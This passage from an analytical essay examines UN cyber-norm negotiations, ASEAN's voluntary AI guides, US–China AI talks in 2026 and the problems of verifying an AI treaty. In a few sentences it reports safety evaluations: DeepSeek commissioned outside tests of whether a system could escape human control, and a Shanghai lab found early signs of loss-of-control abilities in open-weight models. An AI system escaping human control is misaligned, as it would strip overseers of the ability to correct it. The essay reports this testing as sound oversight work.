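### The parallel process

To get around the veto, Tan and Ang proposed at the OEWG's final session in July 2025 that outside experts hold their own meetings on difficult legal and technical questions, then present consolidated reports to the main meetings of the Global Mechanism. Diplomats call such meetings track 2 when only non-officials take part, and track 1.5 when officials join them. Tan and Ang would accept either. No state could veto a participant, and the experts would have time to examine a subject properly. In July 2026, the 14 organisations that spoke in the plenary's stakeholder session had four minutes each, and CENS was not among them.

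The weakness is that nobody has to read the reports. Delegations that skipped the outsiders' session at the OEWG could just as easily ignore their papers. Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that channels outside the negotiations cannot replace a seat where states draft the text, because positions have often hardened by the time outsiders can react. A parallel process could reduce this problem by delivering its reports well before each annual plenary. It would also help if delegations sent the experts questions in advance, as EU Cyber Direct recommends for the thematic groups, since a foreign ministry is more likely to read an answer it asked for.

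A consolidated report also has to reconcile experts who disagree. In the July session, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations preferred binding agreements to voluntary norms, while InternetLab, a Brazilian think tank, wanted the thematic groups to work within the existing framework and avoid parallel rule-making. The report would lose much of its value if it left such disputes out. A small delegation would find an account of each position and its consequences more useful than another consensus text.

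In March 2026, Tan and Ang said that their proposal had been well received but needed national, regional or international support. They named no sponsor to pay for it. Singapore would be a natural host, and RSIS already brings Chinese and US scholars together in its Trilateral Exchange. But funding from a single government could revive the complaint about political bias, and RSIS would gain influence from a process that two of its researchers had proposed. Several sponsors from different regions would be better, though harder to arrange.

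Tan and Ang do not rely on this proposal alone. They point out that outsiders can teach at the centres in Singapore and Bangkok, and at ASEAN's defence cybersecurity centre, without UN accreditation. This is probably their best answer to the veto, because Russia, which can keep a lecturer out of a plenary in New York, has no say over who teaches a course in Singapore.

### The July 2026 session and the thematic groups

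The first substantive plenary, on 20–24 July, largely fits the forecast. States adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027, which they had failed to do in March, but remained divided over binding rules. They even disagreed about how to appoint the four diplomats who would lead the thematic groups. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others wanted all member states to elect or approve them instead of leaving the choice to the chair, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

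Four months is a short test, and almost any outcome would fit a forecast of "incremental, if any" progress. The more interesting part of the forecast is that practical work would do better. In July, that work brought promising proposals but few results. Thailand asked for capacity building to remain at the core of the forum's work, with help on national laws and on threats from AI and quantum computing. EU Cyber Direct, writing after the session, also expects modest practical results first. The first item on its list is turning the contact directory into a working tool for crises, which implies that the directory is not yet one.

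More training material will not be enough. Chatham House, the British think tank, told the plenary that many states already have practical guidance but lack the money, staff or institutions to use it. Developing Capacity, a specialist firm, wanted the capacity-building group to match states with suitable help and find more funding. Whether states get the help and resources they need is a more demanding test of progress than the number of workshops held.

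Australia and Egypt will lead the thematic group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the one on capacity building. Both groups first meet in December 2026. The chair has set up a pool of experts to brief them and circulated questions for them in November. UNIDIR lists outside participation as a matter that still needs discussion, so the groups may have to spend part of their first week deciding who can speak.

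## How far Ang's approach to cyber norms carries over to AI

Ang also writes about AI governance, but he rarely compares it explicitly with cyber norms. His main article on the subject, published with Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano in *The Straits Times* in December 2023, compares AI with nuclear weapons. It lists cyberattacks among the harms that AI could make worse, but does not mention the eleven norms or the UN groups behind them. A commentary from September 2024 comes closer, with a proposal to use ASEAN's cyber defence bodies against AI-generated propaganda. The later AI publications on his RSIS staff profile deal mostly with crime and energy. Readers therefore have to infer most parallels between his work in the two fields, and not all of them hold.

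### The comparison with nuclear weapons

*We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (Sagun-Trajano and Ang, 2023) begins with UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for an international AI agency. The proposal reminded many people of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and some wanted a treaty against the spread of AI like the one for nuclear weapons, with inspectors to enforce it.

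The two authors describe two races to develop AI. Armed forces compete for AI-guided weapons, which could react to one another faster than any human can intervene, much as automated trading programs did when they caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Companies and governments also compete for the best commercial tools, and companies release these without adequate safeguards because each wants to be first.

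They have some sympathy for a treaty. The nuclear treaty came after five states had the bomb, and they suggest that governments could do better with AI by acting before the technology takes off. But they see serious obstacles. Private companies develop much of AI, so a treaty between states would have limited effect. Developing AI takes only an ordinary office, not the reactors and enrichment plants that a bomb requires. Someone can also test an AI tool discreetly, for example by launching an anonymous hate campaign, while a nuclear test is conspicuous. They say cooperation between the United States and China would help most but is improbable while each side treats AI as an arms race and tries to constrain the other.

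They therefore rely on international bodies that bring governments together, common safety standards, company safeguards that regulators enforce, and pressure on the major powers through diplomacy, trade and moral persuasion. They cite as a good example the guidelines on building secure AI systems, which 18 countries, including Singapore, had endorsed that November. They also ask why China and Russia had no part in them.

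Like Ang's cyber advice, this makes use of whatever states will accept while the great powers disagree. But in 2018 he could advise ASEAN to adopt a finished list of cyber norms that China, Russia and the United States had all helped to write, whereas in 2023 he and his co-author were asking the major powers to create norms for AI.

### Whether a treaty can reach private companies

A government can accept a treaty obligation and then pass a law that makes its companies comply, so the treaty does not have to bind them directly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these records with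 inventories of chips.

Governments may still be reluctant to impose this on their own industry, and the 2023 article reasonably points to their difficulties with social media companies. But a lack of political will would weaken voluntary standards at least as much as a treaty.

Companies have recently done more without a treaty. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. Leading Chinese companies have since begun to change. Tencent published 81 pages on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for the most serious risks, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes this to debates abroad and growing pressure within China, where officials plan a law covering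 the whole life cycle of AI. This gives some support to the 2023 hope that outside pressure would produce safeguards.

### What developers can hide

Training the most advanced AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which the United States subjects to export controls. The claim that AI needs only an office is therefore wrong about training these models, though it is right about using or copying one. Daley notes that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could compel operators to hand over logs of how they had used the centres.

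Copying is much easier to conceal. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can extract the logic of publicly released models without breaking into any system. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains another model on a strong model's answers to many questions. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy.

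Whether misuse is visible depends on where the model runs. In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to write divisive articles about the US presidential campaign, and linked them to Iran with the help of Microsoft's intelligence reports. Ang and Faizal (2024), in *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*, use this case themselves, although it doesn't fit well with the earlier claim that misuse is hard to detect. OpenAI could find the operation because the requests passed through its servers, but no one can monitor a downloaded model in this way.

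The comparison also oversimplifies the nuclear case. Daley writes that in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests. Both inspection numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and an AI agreement would need similar judgments.

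Daley doubts that better technology would solve the problem of verification. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a laboratory is complying may also learn its secrets. If they see less, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use them to demand more intrusive checks. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance also has little reason to let anyone monitor its progress.

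### The US–China talks of 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. The two countries had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year suspension, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other.

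The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he did not describe any. China's official account had one line on the subject, about better coordination and keeping AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is close to the 2023 article's request to the major militaries. Thorbecke calls it the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

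So the 2023 forecast was partly wrong. It made cooperation depend on the United States and China no longer treating AI as an arms race, but they started talking while still treating it as one. Berkowitz reports that Trump still says beating China matters most. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that even a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But neither government has announced a brake, so the forecast still looks sound on actual restraint.

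The incident channel closely resembles a confidence-building measure, although the 2023 article does not discuss such measures. Ang's cyber work suggests that states would set up a means of communication like this well before they agreed to any limit on what they may do. The channel has the same weakness as the UN's directory of cyber contacts, because knowing whom to call is of little use if the two sides have not agreed what to report.

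### Influence operations and the 2024 webinar

Ang comes closest to applying his cyber advice to AI in the September 2024 commentary, which he wrote with Muhammad Faizal, a research fellow at RSIS. They argue that generative AI gives weaker states and groups more power over information, just as commercial drones gave weaker armed forces a share of air power. They argue that ASEAN should care even about an operation aimed at American voters, because it could affect US defence policy and therefore security in Asia, and because the same methods work across any border.

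Their proposals are familiar from cyber policy. Governments should exchange information on influence operations, and digitally advanced states should train the others. This would make their partners more resilient, which would benefit the trainers too. Ang and Faizal admit that this is harder for defence ministries, which guard their intelligence closely. They suggest that the ministries use an existing platform for sharing information on malware, run by ASEAN's defence cybersecurity centre, and an existing symposium where officials can study the problem with civilian agencies and technology companies. In a July 2024 commentary for RSIS, the two had pointed to Ukraine, where experts credit foreign cyber assistance with helping the country defend itself against Russia.

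The malware platform may not transfer to articles and videos as easily as they suggest. Governments can exchange a malicious file's technical fingerprint without arguing about politics, because the file is malicious in every country. But one government may call an article or video foreign propaganda while another considers it journalism. This old dispute over technology and content divides ASEAN members too. Governments could more safely share technical signs of coordination, such as evidence that one operator controls hundreds of fake accounts.

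A month later Ang was the discussant at an RSIS webinar on whether domestic or international policy should lead in governing AI. One of the speakers, Robert Trager of Oxford, proposed international standards, incentives for states to adopt them through specialised bodies like the UN's aviation agency, and a reporting mechanism to help with enforcement. That would go well beyond the cyber norms, under which states can choose whether to report on their own efforts.

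Ang focused on the cybersecurity risks of AI, including its use to create weapons and disrupt the financial sector. According to RSIS's *AI Governance* (2024), he said that governments and companies had complementary roles, but that geopolitical tension and technology companies' outsized influence could complicate matters. Audience members asked how effective soft and hard law are for AI, but RSIS's summary includes no reply from Ang.

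### Voluntary guides and the case for binding rules

ASEAN has approached AI much as it approached cyber norms. Its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024, sets out principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and lets each member apply them as its circumstances allow. A supplement on generative AI followed in early 2025. Brunei drew on the guide when it wrote its own, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*.

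Ang and his co-author on the arms race article examined this approach in *Soft but Ethical* (August 2025). In the abstract, which RSIS carries, they say voluntary principles keep regulation flexible and help national systems work together. They also list problems, including legal fragmentation, a lack of enforceable safeguards and growing concern about misuse. They conclude that ASEAN must balance innovation with "binding safeguards".

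This is compatible with Ang's advice on cyberspace, where he was content to build on voluntary norms, because AI safeguards mostly concern companies and other organisations rather than governments. These organisations already have to obey national law, so a parliament can bind them without a treaty. Cyber norms mostly concern what governments do to one another, and no higher authority can enforce them. Even cyber norms need binding national law, however, since a response team may be unable to demand a hosting company's records without it. The abstract does not specify whether ASEAN or its members would make the new safeguards binding.

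Sagun Trajano (2025) is more specific, recommending in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* that ASEAN review its guidelines and assess which members are technically ready for enforceable rules, with Singapore as the benchmark. Sagun Trajano argues that ASEAN promises AI that protects people, while people already use AI to make deepfakes during elections. ASEAN has no parliament that could legislate for the region, so members would have to align their own regulations. Singapore is an awkward choice of leader because it has kept its AI rules largely voluntary, which Sagun Trajano acknowledges keeps it competitive and makes agreements with countries outside the region easier.

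Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* calls for a binding regional agreement and cites ASEAN's 2002 treaty on smoke haze as evidence that members can accept one. The precedent is discouraging, because Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify the treaty until 2014, and the region had one of its worst hazes the following year.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that voluntary principles give the many ASEAN members that are not ready for AI regulation time to catch up. Fulcrum reports that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no data protection law at the start of 2026, and that only about a third of Timor-Leste's population used the internet in 2023. Few officials there could enforce a detailed AI law. But the Lowy Institute also warns that members could diverge by following European, American or Chinese models. It recommends a regional review mechanism,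 national AI offices, and money and technical support for members that are behind.

Some ASEAN members have begun making their own AI laws. In September 2025, Sagun Trajano wrote that no ASEAN state had a dedicated, binding AI law. Vietnam passed one that December. It sorts AI systems by risk, roughly as the EU does, and takes effect in phases over four years from March 2026. Thailand is drafting its own. Fulcrum describes an emerging pattern of voluntary guidance that rests on binding laws in areas such as data protection and cybersecurity. At the regional level, officials finished negotiating a digital economy agreement in May 2026 and planned to sign it in November, according to IRSEA's *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace*. Fulcrum expected the agreement to include AI in a chapter on emerging issues.

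If members are going to write separate laws anyway, the review mechanism looks more useful than another set of principles. It would give them a regular chance to find where their rules conflict, which ASEAN's checklist for the cyber norms does not provide either.

### Jayakumar's forecast

Shashi Jayakumar, the former head of CENS, directly compared AI rules with cyber norms in *Ethics and Philosophy and Technology Are Colliding Right Now* (2023). He expected major states to profess support for AI rules while making sure that these were non-binding or left their own interests alone. He thought a binding global agreement and any means of verifying it were probably decades away. He expected ASEAN's guide to contain only what every member could already accept. Singapore would probably play a leading part, as it had on cyber norms, but he thought it should not let the region's hesitancy hold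 it back. He cites Ang's 2018 commentary.

Ang's approach to cyber norms has carried over well to AI diplomacy between states. ASEAN's AI guide was voluntary, and the guardrails Trump announced in Shenzhen have no published content. The approach carries over less well within countries, where governments can regulate companies without waiting for other governments, as Vietnam has done.

### Speed, expertise and verification

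AI rules also become outdated faster. The eleven cyber norms have kept their wording since 2015, while ASEAN's AI guide needed a supplement within about a year. The cyber norms last partly because they describe a harm, such as damage to a power station's systems, whatever tool the attacker uses. A rule about a particular type of AI system goes out of date much sooner. AI norms that focused on harm would probably last longer but give developers less practical guidance.

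Both fields need outside experts, but the experts have different roles. At the UN cyber talks, companies and think tanks mainly advise, and a single government can shut them out. In AI, private developers know the most about the systems and are also the ones that rules would restrain. An AI version of the parallel expert process that Tan and Ang propose for cyberspace would need these companies to take part and independent researchers to check what they say. Some independent research already exists. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

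The difference between AI and cyberspace on verification counts against the 2023 article. Nobody can count the intrusion tools a state holds, so investigators usually start with an attack and work backwards. A large data centre, however, is visible before anyone trains a model in it. Limits on frontier training should therefore be easier to check than limits on cyber operations, though limits on copying or using a model would be about as hard to check as those on cyber operations.

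Daley points out that monitoring would depend on other states that host the relevant chips and cloud services. This could give Southeast Asia a larger role than it had in writing the cyber norms, when Malaysia was the only ASEAN member with an expert in the group. Jayakumar mentions a report that Chinese entrepreneurs had discussed sending models to countries such as Singapore to train them on better hardware, and thinks this could lead the US to put pressure on Singapore. Ang's 2018 case for regional action on cyberspace may be stronger for AI, because ASEAN members would have bargaining power.

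They would also have more to lose. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that its national AI system used a model from DeepSeek. That October it signed a trade agreement with the United States. According to Fulcrum, the agreement discourages preferential deals with any country that jeopardises essential US interests, and Malaysia faces higher tariffs if it does not comply. A government in that position may want to keep its commitments on AI as vague as ASEAN has kept its position on the law of cyberspace.
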